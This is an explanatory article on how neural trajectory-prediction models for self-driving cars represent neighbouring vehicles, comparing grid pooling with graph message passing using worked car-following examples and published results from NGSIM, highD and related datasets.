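# How vehicle trajectory prediction models represent neighbouring road users: grid pooling, graph message passing and irregular arrangements

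## The prediction task and what counts as an interaction

Trajectory prediction is the task of estimating where a road user will be over the next few seconds from its recent movement and its surroundings. A self-driving car needs these estimates because braking and steering take time, so it has to act on where other vehicles are going as well as where they are now. Researchers have used the physics of motion, hand-written driving rules and, over roughly the past decade, neural networks that learn from recorded traffic. Drivers react to one another, so a network that predicts one vehicle's path needs some representation of the vehicles around it. Two common representations are grid pooling, which places the neighbours in the cells of a spatial grid around the vehicle, and graph message passing, which treats road users as nodes in a graph and exchanges information along the links between them.

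### Inputs and outputs

In most self-driving systems, perception software turns camera, radar and lidar (laser-ranging) signals into a list of nearby road users. Each has a track, a record of its position at regular moments in the recent past. The predictor extends these tracks into the future. The planner then rules out any path for the car that would collide with a predicted track, and chooses among the rest. In *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers train predictors on clean tracks, while the tracks in a moving car are often noisy or incomplete.

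Deo and Trivedi (2018), in *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, predict the future positions of one motorway vehicle, called the target vehicle. The input $X$ holds the past 3 seconds of positions for the target vehicle and for every vehicle in its own or an adjacent lane within 90 feet (27 m) ahead or behind. The output $Y$ is the target vehicle's position at each step of the next 5 seconds, relative to its current position. Other set-ups use different durations. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, give the model 1 second of history and require it to predict the next 8 seconds. Many models also take a detailed map of lanes, crossings and traffic signals as input.

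The same past can lead to several futures, so models usually estimate a probability distribution $P(Y \mid X)$ or predict a few candidate paths, each with a probability. Deo and Trivedi's model covers six manoeuvres: keeping lane, moving left or moving right, each with or without braking.

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) is 20 m behind another travelling at 15 m/s. In the constant-velocity baseline, the simplest prediction, each vehicle keeps its present speed and direction whatever its neighbours do. The gap closes at 5 m/s, so the baseline predicts that the cars will touch after 4 seconds and overlap by 5 m after 5 seconds. A real driver would brake or change lane. Braking gently at 1.25 m/s², for example, would match the speeds after 4 seconds and leave a gap of 10 m. The driver brakes because of the car ahead, and nothing in the rear car's own track beforehand indicates the braking.

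### What counts as an interaction

The review *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) adopts a definition of interaction that Markkula and colleagues proposed for all road users in 2020. An interaction is a situation in which at least two road users behave as though influenced by the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. Road users can therefore be close together without interacting. For example, the review does not count two drivers on different arms of a junction as interacting when traffic lights govern them both, even if they are only a few metres apart.

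The review also requires the road users to influence each other, so the car-following example is a borderline case because the driver in front may not notice the car behind. Prediction research generally uses "interaction" more loosely, for the influence of one road user's movement on another's, so a driver braking in response to the car in front counts as one.

Ettinger and colleagues measured interaction by predicting vehicle B's future twice, once normally and once with vehicle A's actual future as an extra input. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If A has no bearing on B, the divergence should be near zero. It exceeded 10 for 73% of pairs in a set of scenes chosen for interaction, against 48% in their ordinary test set. However, A's future can help predict B's without A influencing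 B, as when two cars set off at the same green light and neither driver reacts to the other.

### The Intelligent Driver Model and the limits of hand-written rules

Traffic engineers had written the influence of the car in front as a formula long before neural networks took up the problem. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to reproduce jams on German motorways. It gives a car's acceleration as

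$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, $s$ the gap to the car in front and $\Delta v$ the closing speed. The parameters are the maximum acceleration $a$, a comfortable deceleration $b$, the time gap $T$ the driver likes to keep and the gap $s_0$ left in a standing queue. $s^*$ is the gap the driver currently wants. On an empty road $s$ is very large, so the last term is close to zero and the car accelerates towards $v_0$. When the actual gap is well short of the desired one, the last term dominates and the car brakes. The car in front affects the acceleration only through $s$ and $\Delta v$.

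Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, list typical settings for a passenger car: $v_0$ = 120 km/h, $T$ = 1.5 s, $s_0$ = 2 m, $a$ = 1.4 m/s² and $b$ = 2 m/s². For the car at 20 m/s, these give a desired gap of 2 + 30 + 29.9, or about 62 m, against an actual gap of 20 m. The formula then gives a deceleration of about 12 m/s². The car should brake, but not nearly this hard, and Kesting and colleagues take 8 m/s² as a car's physical limit. If the car in front held its speed, steady braking at little more than 0.6 m/s² would be enough to avoid contact.

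The model overreacts because its braking term protects against the worst case, in which the driver in front suddenly brakes to a standstill. Human drivers normally trust that this will not happen. Kesting and colleagues therefore added a second calculation that assumes the leader's acceleration stays constant for the next few seconds. When the danger under that assumption is mild, the corrected model brakes at close to the comfortable rate, about 2.7 m/s² in the example. They made the correction for cut-ins, where a car changes lane into a short gap and $s$ drops instantly.

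Merges and junctions are harder to handle in this way. The IDM takes the car in front as an input, but at a merge the two drivers are still settling which of them will go first. It also describes a single lane, without sideways movement. Treiber and colleagues note that simulating an on-ramp vehicle by vehicle would take a multi-lane model with explicit lane changes. One can keep adding rules, or add a cost function that penalises dangerous configurations of vehicles. Deo and Trivedi grant that such methods need no training data and can carry over to new traffic configurations, but their quality depends on how well the function is designed. A learned model avoids this dependence but needs a large and varied set of recordings.

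Fitting the formula to data does not always fix its problems. In *Graph Neural Networks for Modelling Traffic Participant Interaction*, Diehl, Brunner and colleagues (2019) tuned the IDM on German motorway recordings and got a "comfortable" deceleration of 12.17 m/s² and a time gap of 0.12 s, values that no real driver would have. The paper prints the formula without the square on the braking term, which may partly explain these values, but they still show how easily the parameters lose their physical meaning when a search procedure is free to choose them.

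### Turning a track into a vector

A neural network needs each track as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. For several years the usual tool for producing it was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a running state from each step to the next. At every step the LSTM combines the new position with its current state. Learned multipliers between 0 and 1, called gates, set how much of the old state to keep, how much of the new input to add and how much to pass on. After the last step the state is a summary of the whole track, which in Deo and Trivedi's model is a vector of 64 numbers. They sample positions five times a second, so the rear car in the example arrives as points 4 m apart and the front car as points 3 m apart. The same weights encode every vehicle, so the same entry in two vectors has the same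 meaning. The rear car's vector contains nothing about the front car until the grid or graph adds that information. A second LSTM, the decoder, then converts the encoded information into future positions step by step.

### The recordings

Researchers train models on recorded traffic and test them on parts of the recordings held back from training. Five datasets appear often.

- NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation) dates from 2005 and 2006, when the US Department of Transportation filmed traffic from tall buildings at four American sites. The purpose, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007), was research on driver behaviour for traffic simulation. Prediction researchers have made heavy use of its 90 minutes of motorway traffic on the I-80 and US-101 in California.
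- highD covers 110,000 vehicles in 16.5 hours of drone video from six German motorway sites. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, made it partly because raw NGSIM tracks contain false collisions and physically impossible accelerations. They flew only in sunny, windless weather.
- nuScenes has 1,000 urban scenes of 20 seconds each, which an instrumented car recorded in two cities, with maps.
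- Waymo Open Motion holds about 570 hours from six US cities. Ettinger and colleagues searched a far larger archive for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. They also labelled the interacting pairs.
- INTERACTION is drone footage from a small number of sites in four countries. Its makers picked places such as roundabouts, and times such as rush hour, where drivers have to negotiate.

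The Waymo tracks are cleaner than tracks a car could produce while driving, because the labelling software ran afterwards and could use frames from before and after each moment.

### Measuring the error

The standard measures compare predicted positions with recorded ones. For a predicted path $\hat{p}$ and a recorded path $p$ over $T$ steps, the average displacement error is

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert$$

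and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone. In the car-following example, constant velocity is wrong by 0.6, 2.5, 5.6, 10 and 15 m at seconds one to five, which makes an ADE of 6.75 m and an FDE of 15 m. Some researchers report the root mean square error (RMSE) instead. It squares each error before averaging, so large misses weigh more: errors of 1 m and 7 m have a mean of 4 m and an RMSE of 5 m.

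Deo and Trivedi point out that squaring the errors can favour a model that predicts the average of several possible manoeuvres. Suppose the rear driver will overtake, with equal chances of going left or right, and lanes are 3.5 m wide. A model that predicts one side has an error of 0 half the time and 7 m the other half, for an RMSE of about 4.9 m. A model that predicts the middle lane is always 3.5 m out and scores better, even though the slower car is in that lane.

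Best-of-several error avoids this. The model submits $K$ paths, six in Ettinger and colleagues' experiments, and minADE is the ADE of the closest one. However, minADE ignores the probabilities the model assigns to the paths. A model could give 60% to a path straight into the car ahead and 10% to the braking that actually happened, and still have a minADE of zero. Ettinger and colleagues found that allowing more guesses was enough to keep improving minADE. They also report the overlap rate, which is the share of predictions in which the most probable path runs through another road user.

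Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes the predicted probabilities into account. It is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to what really happened, so lower is better. For example, the constant-velocity prediction is 10 m off in distance along the road at 4 seconds. Considering only that distance, a bell curve centred on the wrong position has an NLL of about 14 if its standard deviation is 2 m, and about 3.7 if its standard deviation is 10 m. NLL therefore penalises confident mistakes most. However, it has no direct physical meaning and cannot be converted into metres.

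Miss rate is the share of cases in which the prediction is wrong by more than a set threshold, often 2 m at the final step. Ettinger and colleagues use separate thresholds along and across the road, because predicting the wrong lane is a different kind of error from predicting a slightly wrong speed. The thresholds are tighter for slow vehicles and for near-term predictions.

All of these are averages over a dataset, and most driving is uneventful. Vehicles usually go straight at constant speed, and Diehl and colleagues report that only about 5% of cars in highD change lane. If a model has an error of 0.5 m on 95 uneventful test cases and 10 m on five interactive ones, its mean error is 0.98 m. A second model with errors of 0.25 m and 13 m on the same cases would average 0.89 m and rank higher on a leaderboard, despite being worse on the interactive cases.

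The choice of test cases greatly affects measured error. On NGSIM, a constant-velocity baseline has an RMSE of 0.73 m at one second and 6.68 m at five in Deo and Trivedi's test. On Waymo's data, its average error for vehicles over 8 seconds is 11.0 m, but Ettinger and colleagues deliberately favoured targets that do not move straight at constant velocity, so this figure overstates its error in ordinary traffic. They also proposed a score, mean average precision, that counts confident wrong paths as errors and averages over eight shapes of movement, so that rare U-turns have the same weight as driving straight. Waymo's *interaction prediction* challenge ranks entries by a later variant of this score, then by miss rate.

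Even a fair average may be a poor guide to how well a car drives. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) connected predictors to a planner, ran 9,059 real-world scenarios and found only a weak relation between a predictor's ADE and how well the car drove. This is plausible from geometry alone, because a 2 m error can put a neighbour in the car's own path if it is sideways but makes no difference to the planner if it is along an empty lane. But their driving score combines collisions with comfort and travel time, so the weak relation does not by itself show that predictors with low error lead to more crashes.

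## How grid pooling represents neighbours, and why it handles irregular arrangements badly

The encoder turns each track into a vector of fixed length, but the number of tracks varies and the next layer needs an input of fixed size. Joining the neighbours' vectors end to end would produce an input whose size varied with the traffic and whose order was arbitrary. Grid pooling avoids both problems by placing a fixed grid of cells around the target vehicle. Each neighbour's vector goes into the cell that covers its position, and the other cells hold zeros. The filled grid, called the social tensor, has the same size however many neighbours there are.

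### Social LSTM

Alahi, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Social LSTM*, introduced the method to predict how people walk through crowds. Every person has an LSTM with the same weights, whose state $h$ is a vector of 128 numbers. At each time step $t$, the social tensor for person $i$ is

$$H^i_t(m,n,:) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \mathbf{1}_{mn}\left[x^j_t - x^i_t,\; y^j_t - y^i_t\right] h^j_{t-1}$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of neighbours, and $\mathbf{1}_{mn}$ equals 1 if neighbour $j$'s position relative to person $i$ falls in cell $(m,n)$ and 0 otherwise. Each cell holds the sum of the states of the neighbours in it. Alahi and colleagues use a grid of 32 by 32 cells and sum the cells in blocks of 8 by 8, which leaves a 4 by 4 grid with 128 numbers per cell, or 2,048 in all. A fully connected layer, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, turns these into a shorter vector. The person's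 LSTM takes that vector and the person's own position as its next input.

Neighbours therefore affect the state at every step. During prediction, the model rebuilds the grid from the positions it has just predicted. If one walker's predicted path bends to avoid another, a third walker's grid at the next step shows the first walker in its new position.

Adding states together loses information. If one entry of the state measured acceleration, two people in a cell with values of +2 and −2 would have a sum of 0, the same as two people walking steadily. Alahi and colleagues acknowledge that the pooling only partly preserves the neighbours' spatial information.

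They also tested a simpler version whose cells hold only the number of people in them. Averaged over five sets of recordings, the displacement error was 0.44 for an LSTM without neighbours, 0.28 with the counts and 0.27 with the full states, so most of the gain came from knowing where people were. In the most crowded set, however, replacing the counts with full states reduced the error from 0.35 to 0.27. The motion in the states probably matters more on a motorway, because a leader doing 15 m/s and one doing 20 m/s can occupy the same cell, but only the slower one forces a follower at 20 m/s to brake.

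### Convolutional social pooling

Deo and Trivedi adapted the method to motorway traffic in four steps.

**Encoding.** As described earlier, the shared LSTM turns each track into 64 numbers.

The grid follows the road, with three columns for the target vehicle's lane and the lane on each side, and 13 rows of 15 feet (4.6 m), about one car length. The social tensor has 13 × 3 × 64 = 2,496 entries. Deo and Trivedi fill it once, at the moment of prediction, so the model does not update the neighbours' positions as it predicts the target vehicle's next 5 seconds.

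Social LSTM summarises the grid with a fully connected layer that has separate weights for every entry of every cell, so it treats adjacent cells as no more alike than cells at opposite ends of the grid. Training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. If no training scene has a vehicle in a particular cell, its inputs are always zero and its weights keep their random initial values. A vehicle that later appears there when the model is in use will have an arbitrary effect on the prediction, even if the training data had thousands of vehicles one row further forward.

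Deo and Trivedi replaced the fully connected layer with two convolutional layers and a max-pooling layer. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a filter, over the grid and computes a weighted sum at each position. A 3 by 3 filter needs 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, whereas each output of a fully connected layer needs 2,496. Because the filter uses the same weights at every position, a pattern learned from a braking car in one row also applies in the next. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest of several adjacent outputs, so a small shift in a neighbour's position often leaves the result unchanged.

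**Decoding.** The target vehicle's own state goes through a separate layer that reduces it to 32 numbers, and the model joins these to the summary of the grid. From the joined vector it estimates the probability of each of the six manoeuvres $m_i$. The decoder LSTM then produces a path for each manoeuvre, with a two-dimensional bell curve for the position at every future step. The complete prediction is the weighted sum

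$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{i} P(Y \mid m_i, X)\, P(m_i \mid X)$$

The definition of a manoeuvre affects what the probabilities mean. A vehicle counts as braking if its average speed over the next 5 seconds is less than 0.8 times its present speed, which is 16 m/s in the car-following example. A driver who brakes gently for 4 seconds and then follows at 15 m/s averages 17 m/s, so this response to the leader counts as normal driving. The predicted path can still move closer to the correct one, but a planner that used only the probability of braking would miss the slowdown.

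### The car-following example in the grid

Assume both cars are 4.5 m long. The gap between them is 20 m, so the leader's centre is 24.5 m, or about 80 feet, ahead of the target's centre. With the cells centred on the target, the fifth row ahead covers 67.5 to 82.5 feet. The leader's 64 numbers go into the middle column of that row, and the other 38 cells are empty if there is no other traffic.

Moving the leader 2.1 feet (65 cm) further away puts it in the sixth row, which changes the input to every filter that covers the affected rows. Moving it 12 feet (3.7 m) closer leaves it in the same cell, because that cell covers all gaps from 16.1 to 20.6 m.

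This matters more at short distances. To avoid contact with a leader that holds its speed, a driver closing at 5 m/s needs to brake at 0.6 m/s² if the leader is at the far edge of the fifth row and 0.8 m/s² if it is at the near edge. In the second row, the gap ranges from 2.4 to 6.9 m, so the braking needed ranges from 1.8 m/s², which is comfortable, to 5.3 m/s², which is emergency braking.

The model can recover some of the lost precision. Deo and Trivedi measure all positions relative to the target vehicle, including those in the neighbours' tracks, so a neighbour's 64 numbers may still contain its exact distance as well as the rough position given by its cell. But nothing in the design guarantees that the encoder, two layers of filters and max-pooling will preserve that distance.

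### Training and testing on different cells

Deo and Trivedi tested how much the choice of layer matters when vehicles appear in unfamiliar cells. They removed from the training set every scene with a vehicle in an odd-numbered row of the target's lane, and from the test set every scene with a vehicle in an even-numbered row. If the rows are counted outwards from the target vehicle, the leader in the example is in the fifth row, so the model would be trained on leaders in the fourth and sixth rows but only tested on leaders in the fifth.

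The fully connected version's error rose almost to that of an LSTM that ignores neighbours, while the convolutional version's error rose less. This fits the explanation about untrained weights, since a filter trained on the fourth and sixth rows learns weights that are also useful in the fifth.

The comparison between the two layers is fair because both were trained and tested on the same reduced data, but the size of the fall is harder to interpret. In dense traffic, the target's lane probably has a vehicle in at least one odd row, so the filter removed many crowded scenes along with the intended ones, and both versions had less to learn from. Real traffic would also never leave out every second row. A model is likely to lack examples of rarer arrangements, such as a motorcycle between two lanes, and for those the training set may have no similar scene in the next row either.

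On ordinary test data, the difference between the two layers is small. In Deo and Trivedi's results, the RMSE at 5 seconds was 4.37 m with convolution and 4.55 m without. Hasan, Solernou and colleagues (2021), in *Maneuver-Aware Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, rebuilt both in one code base and got 3.87 m with convolution and 3.83 m without. Convolution seems to help mainly when the arrangement is new to the model.

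### Where irregular arrangements cause trouble

Deo and Trivedi's grid suits queues of cars in parallel lanes, and it works less well as traffic departs from that pattern.

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car covers the model's 90-foot (27 m) range in 0.9 seconds. With the typical IDM settings given earlier, a driver at that speed wants a gap of 2 + 30 × 1.5 = 47 m, so the car in front is normally outside the grid. In steady traffic, it is inside the grid only at speeds of about 50 km/h or less. The grid's range therefore suits the congested parts of the NGSIM recordings better than a free-flowing motorway.

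The limit matters most when a fast car approaches a slow queue. Suppose the car is doing 30 m/s and the queue 5 m/s. To brake at a comfortable 2 m/s², the driver has to start when the gap is 156 m. When the last car of the queue enters the grid, the gap is about 23 m, and a driver still at full speed would have to brake at 13.6 m/s² to avoid contact, well above the 8 m/s² that a car can manage. An attentive driver will have been braking for several seconds by then, and the target vehicle's own track will show it. If the driver has not yet reacted, the model's inputs contain no sign of the need to brake until the queue enters the grid, when it is too late to avoid a collision.

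A grid cell is 4.6 m long and as wide as a lane, and a motorcycle is a little over 2 m long, so two motorcycles can ride in the same cell, side by side or one behind the other. If the cell holds one vector, one motorcycle is left out of the input. If it holds a sum, as in Social LSTM, the model receives a combined vector that may match neither motorcycle. Cars rarely share a cell, because the centres of two cars in the same lane are almost always at least one row apart.

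An articulated lorry 16.5 m long is as long as three and a half rows, but the grid stores it at a single point. If such a lorry replaces the leader in the example and the gap stays at 20 m, the lorry's centre is 30.5 m (100 feet) ahead. That is beyond the 90-foot limit, so the lorry is missing from the input, although its rear bumper is exactly where the car's was. A lorry in the left lane whose tail is level with the target vehicle's tail covers four rows of that lane, including the cell directly beside the target. The grid puts the lorry's vector in the next cell forward and leaves the cell beside the target empty, as it would be if there were room to change lane.

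**Merging and crossing vehicles.** The grid's columns are lanes, so a vehicle outside those lanes has no cell. A car on a slip road gets one only when its lane runs directly alongside the target vehicle's. The problem is worse at junctions. Three lanes of 3.5 m reach 5.25 m to either side of the target's centre line, so a car crossing from the right at 10 m/s has no cell until about half a second before it reaches that line. Inside the junction, several lanes can cover the same patch of road, and it is unclear which column a turning car belongs in.

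In free-flowing traffic with one vehicle every 60 m or so, each lane has about one vehicle in the grid's 59 m length, so about three of the 39 cells are occupied. Mercat, Gilles and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Head Attention for Joint Multi-Modal Vehicle Motion Forecasting* that such grids also store the same values for an empty stretch of road as for one that the sensors cannot observe. The difference matters to a self-driving car behind a van. NGSIM and highD were recorded by cameras high above the road, which have few blind spots, so a model can do well on these datasets without distinguishing the two cases.

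The NGSIM recordings also contain few lorries and motorcycles, which cause the other problems. *TraPHic* (Chandra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 97% of the road users in NGSIM are cars, under 3% are lorries and 0.4% are motorcycles, so even a complete failure on motorcycles would barely change the average error.

Chandra and colleagues recorded traffic in Asian cities, where cars, buses, rickshaws, scooters, pedestrians and occasionally animals share roads without keeping to lanes. They retrained earlier models on these recordings and predicted 5 seconds ahead. The average error was 3.24 m for a plain encoder–decoder, 3.01 m for Social LSTM and 1.15 m for a version of convolutional social pooling without lane columns. Their own model had an average error of 0.78 m. It accounts for each road user's size, speed and surrounding traffic density, and gives extra weight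 to road users in a half-ellipse ahead.

The convolutional grid helped a great deal even in this traffic, and the more flexible model cut the remaining error by about a third. It is unclear how much of that reduction comes from avoiding the grid's faults, because Chandra and colleagues' model still arranges the encoded neighbours in maps and runs convolutions over them, and it has inputs that the grid model lacks. With only the half-ellipse its error was 1.22 m, and with only the size and behaviour inputs it was 2.33 m, both worse than the convolutional grid's. On NGSIM, which has few lorries and orderly lanes, their model had no clear advantage over earlier ones.

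### Which limits belong to every grid

Some of these faults come from the grid that Deo and Trivedi chose. A longer grid would include distant leaders. Smaller cells would separate the motorcycles, and a lorry could occupy every cell it covers. Square cells in place of lanes would give a crossing car a place in the grid.

However, each of these changes adds cells to the grid. Extending the present rows to 156 m in both directions, far enough to include the approach to the slow queue, takes about 69 rows and 207 cells. Dividing the present area into half-metre squares takes about 2,500 cells, and with 64 numbers in each, the tensor grows from 2,496 entries to about 160,000, most of which would be zero. Mercat and colleagues make the same point about occupancy grids, which record whether each cell is occupied, free or unobserved. These grids solve the problem of blind spots, but they need so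 many cells that each can hold only a few numbers, which leaves little room to describe how a vehicle is moving.

A grid of any size omits vehicles beyond its outer edge and cannot distinguish positions within the same cell. A tiny movement can also change the input abruptly if it takes a vehicle across a cell boundary. Smaller cells make these changes smaller but more frequent.

Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Multi Agent Tensor Fusion for Contextual Trajectory Prediction*, make a good case for grids. They argue that grids keep road users in their spatial arrangement, next to the features of the road. They also point out that comparing every road user with every other requires a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of road users, while the computation needed to fill a grid grows in proportion to that number. Zhao and colleagues use a grid of 30 by 30 cells and add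 together the outputs of convolutions at three scales to preserve fine positions as well as the broad view.

Mercat and colleagues respond to the argument about computation by noting that their scenes always had fewer than 30 vehicles and usually had about 10. Comparing all pairs among 30 vehicles takes 900 entries, far fewer than the tensors above contain. Their response seems right for motorway scenes. Zhao and colleagues' argument is stronger for a crowded city square with hundreds of pedestrians, though even there a model can compare each pedestrian only with those nearby.

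### Repairs to grid pooling

Max-pooling makes the model tolerant of small shifts by discarding some of the detail about where each neighbour is. *A Multi-Modal States based Vehicle Descriptor and Dilated Convolutional Social Pooling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with dilated convolution, in which the filter leaves gaps between the cells it reads. With a gap of one cell, a 3×3 filter covers a 5×5 area using the same nine weights. The model can therefore relate vehicles that are further apart without first losing detail about their positions.

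The RMSE at 5 seconds fell only slightly, from 4.37 m to 4.33 m. Zhang and colleagues also changed the grid to five lanes and nine rows, so even this difference may not come from the dilation. The new grid covers more lanes but reaches only four rows ahead, so it would no longer include the leader in the example, which is in the fifth row.

They also tried giving the model information about vehicle type. Adding speed, acceleration and heading to each track lowered the error to 4.29 m. Adding length, width and class as well raised it to 4.73 m, worse than using positions alone. Compressing all these inputs with a separate network before the LSTM lowered it to 4.23 m. Lorry length probably did not help, despite the problems described above, because lorries are rare in NGSIM and the model had few chances to learn what a length of 16 m implies.

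Two layers of 3-by-3 filters cover five rows, or 75 feet, so no filter covers both a car in the sixth row ahead and one in the sixth row behind. *Non-local Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Messaoud, Yahiaoui and colleagues, 2019) adds an attention mechanism that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, whatever its distance, and keeps local operations for nearby vehicles. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention* (2020) describes this mechanism as operating on the social tensor and relating distant vehicles directly.

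Non-local pooling therefore relates distant vehicles within the grid, but does not help with vehicles outside it or with two vehicles in one cell. *BAT* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collects results in which non-local pooling had an RMSE of 4.30 m at 5 seconds on NGSIM, against 4.37 m for convolutional pooling. On highD it was 2.91 m against 3.27 m, a larger improvement of 11%. Traffic in highD is often fast and widely spaced, which may be why relating distant vehicles helped more there.

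Some models still combine a grid with attention. Raskoti and Li (2024), for example, place the neighbours' features in a grid and then process them with a Transformer, a network built from attention layers.

**Manoeuvre-aware pooling.** Hasan and colleagues dropped the cells. For each neighbour they take the LSTM state and attach its distance $r$ and angle $\phi$ from the target vehicle, and its radial velocity

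$$V_r = V\cos(\theta - \phi)$$

where $V$ is the neighbour's speed relative to the target and $\theta$ its direction of movement. A small network processes each neighbour's numbers separately, and the model then keeps the largest value of each output across all neighbours. The result has the same length for any number of neighbours, in any order.

For the leader in the example, $r$ is 24.5 m and $V_r$ is −5 m/s, negative because the gap is closing. These are essentially the two quantities through which the leader affects the follower in the IDM, and the model now receives them directly instead of inferring them from a cell number and a track. Two motorcycles close together stay separate until the last step. A car approaching at an angle is described by its distance and angle, like any other neighbour, and doesn't need to be assigned to a lane.

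The comparison in one code base allows a cleaner test than most. The errors below are RMSE in metres at 5 seconds on NGSIM.

| Pooling method | All vehicles | Keeping lane | Merging | Left lane change | Right lane change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, summed (Social LSTM) | 3.83 | 3.60 | 4.19 | 5.87 | 7.59 |
| Grid, convolution | 3.87 | 3.72 | 4.18 | 5.88 | 7.76 |
| No grid, sideways and lengthwise offsets | 3.84 | 3.66 | 4.08 | 5.93 | 7.64 |
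| No grid, distance and angle | 3.85 | 3.63 | 3.85 | 5.83 | 7.32 |
| No grid, distance, angle and radial velocity | 3.75 | 3.62 | 4.04 | 5.69 | 6.74 |

Removing the grid made almost no difference by itself. The third method uses exact positions instead of cells and performs about as well as the two grid methods. This is evidence against the view that coarse cells hold grid models back, at least on motorways with orderly traffic. Adding the angle and radial velocity improves predictions, mostly for vehicles that change lane or merge. For right lane changes, the full method's error is 0.85 m lower than the best grid method's. The average error over all vehicles falls by only 0.08 m because lane keeping is so common.

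The merging column is an exception to the pattern, since adding radial velocity gave a worse result than distance and angle alone. The full method also predicts velocity, not just position, so some of its advantage may not come from the pooling. Hasan and colleagues included only neighbours within the area the grid covers, which makes the comparison fair but does not solve the problem of distant neighbours.

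**Polar coordinates on curved roads.** Liao and colleagues also describe positions by distance and angle, and they tested this on roundabouts as well as motorways. They argue that a driver thinks of another car as slightly ahead and to the right, and that this description copes better with bends than rows and columns do. Replacing polar with Cartesian coordinates in their model raised the RMSE on NGSIM from 3.62 m to 4.02 m at 5 seconds. On the roundabouts, the RMSE rose from 0.23 m to 0.76 m at 1 second and from 2.46 m to 3.02 m at 4 seconds.

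Distance and angle can be calculated from sideways and lengthwise offsets, and vice versa, so the improvement must come from one form being easier for the network to learn from. The benefit is therefore plausibly larger where vehicles turn, but its size may also depend on the rest of the network. In Hasan and colleagues' model, the same change on its own hardly affected the overall error.

Convolutional social pooling had an error of 3.92 m at 4 seconds on the roundabouts, compared with 2.46 m for Liao and colleagues' complete model. Their model also uses attention and a measure of driving behaviour, and it outperformed convolutional social pooling on ordinary motorways too, so only part of this gap can be due to the roundabouts' geometry.

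Neither polar method accounts for vehicle size. Both represent a lorry as one point at one distance, although its tail may be 8 m nearer. Hasan and colleagues' pooling also processes each neighbour separately before taking the maximum. If the car in front of the leader is stopping, the model represents it as another neighbour at some distance and angle from the target vehicle, with no link to the leader that will have to brake for it.

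## How graph message passing and attention represent neighbours

A graph represents traffic as nodes, one for each road user, and edges that link pairs of them. Each node starts with a vector that encodes its road user's track. The model then updates every vector in rounds, using information passed along the edges. If the car ahead of the leader brakes, its edge to the leader lets the braking change the leader's vector in the first round, and the leader's edge to the target vehicle passes that change on in the second.

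Edges can have a direction. A one-way edge from the leader to the follower suits car-following, where the influence runs mostly that way.

### Messages, aggregation and update

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, were predicting the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. They found that at least eight existing models fitted one pair of formulas:

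$$m_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} M(h_i, h_j, e_{ij}), \qquad h_i' = U(h_i, m_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of node $i$, $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{ij}$ holds the edge features, the numbers attached to the link between $i$ and $j$. The message function $M$, usually a small neural network, takes the vectors of $i$ and $j$ and the edge features and returns a vector called the message. Aggregation combines the messages, here by adding them. The update function $U$ computes the node's new vector from its old one and the combined message.

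Addition gives the same total in any order, so the order in which the neighbours are listed does not affect $m_i$. A fourth neighbour adds a term to the sum without changing the length of $m_i$, and with no neighbours $m_i$ is zero. The same $M$ applies to every edge and the same $U$ to every node, so the model has as many weights in a scene with three vehicles as in one with thirty. The two motorcycles that shared a grid cell become separate nodes, each with its own edge. Joshi (2025) notes in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* that any operation that ignores order, such as the mean or the maximum, can replace the sum.

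This also removes the problem of untrained cells in fully connected social pooling, because every neighbour goes through the same $M$, with its distance as an input. A network trained on leaders 20 m and 25 m ahead will probably give a sensible message for one at 22 m, but it may give a poor one at 90 m if the training data stopped at 30 m.

Information travels one edge per round. Diehl and colleagues use two rounds, so a vehicle can affect the target from two links away.

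### Why relative position has to be an edge feature

Graph message passing and attention combine neighbours by summing their vectors. The sum doesn't preserve spatial layout as a grid does by placing each vector in the cell for that neighbour's position, so the position has to be encoded in the vector's values.

Suppose the target vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, with one car 10 m ahead at 15 m/s and another 10 m behind at 25 m/s. Both gaps are closing. If the two cars swap places but keep their speeds, both gaps are opening. The neighbours' speeds sum to 40 m/s in both cases, so that sum alone cannot distinguish them.

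The message function has to combine each neighbour's position with its state before the sum. Gilmer and colleagues point out this flaw in an earlier model of molecules, which summed the neighbours' states and the edge features separately. In the example, separate sums are the same for both arrangements, because the speeds sum to 40 and the relative positions, +10 and −10, sum to 0. Even multiplying position by speed before summing would distinguish them, since $10 \times 15 - 10 \times 25$ is −100 and the swapped arrangement gives +100.

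Deo and Trivedi avoid part of this problem by measuring every track relative to the one target vehicle. A graph model, however, can predict all vehicles at once, and each vehicle's vector is then used for several targets at different distances. Distance is a property of a pair of vehicles, so it is natural to store it on the edge between them.

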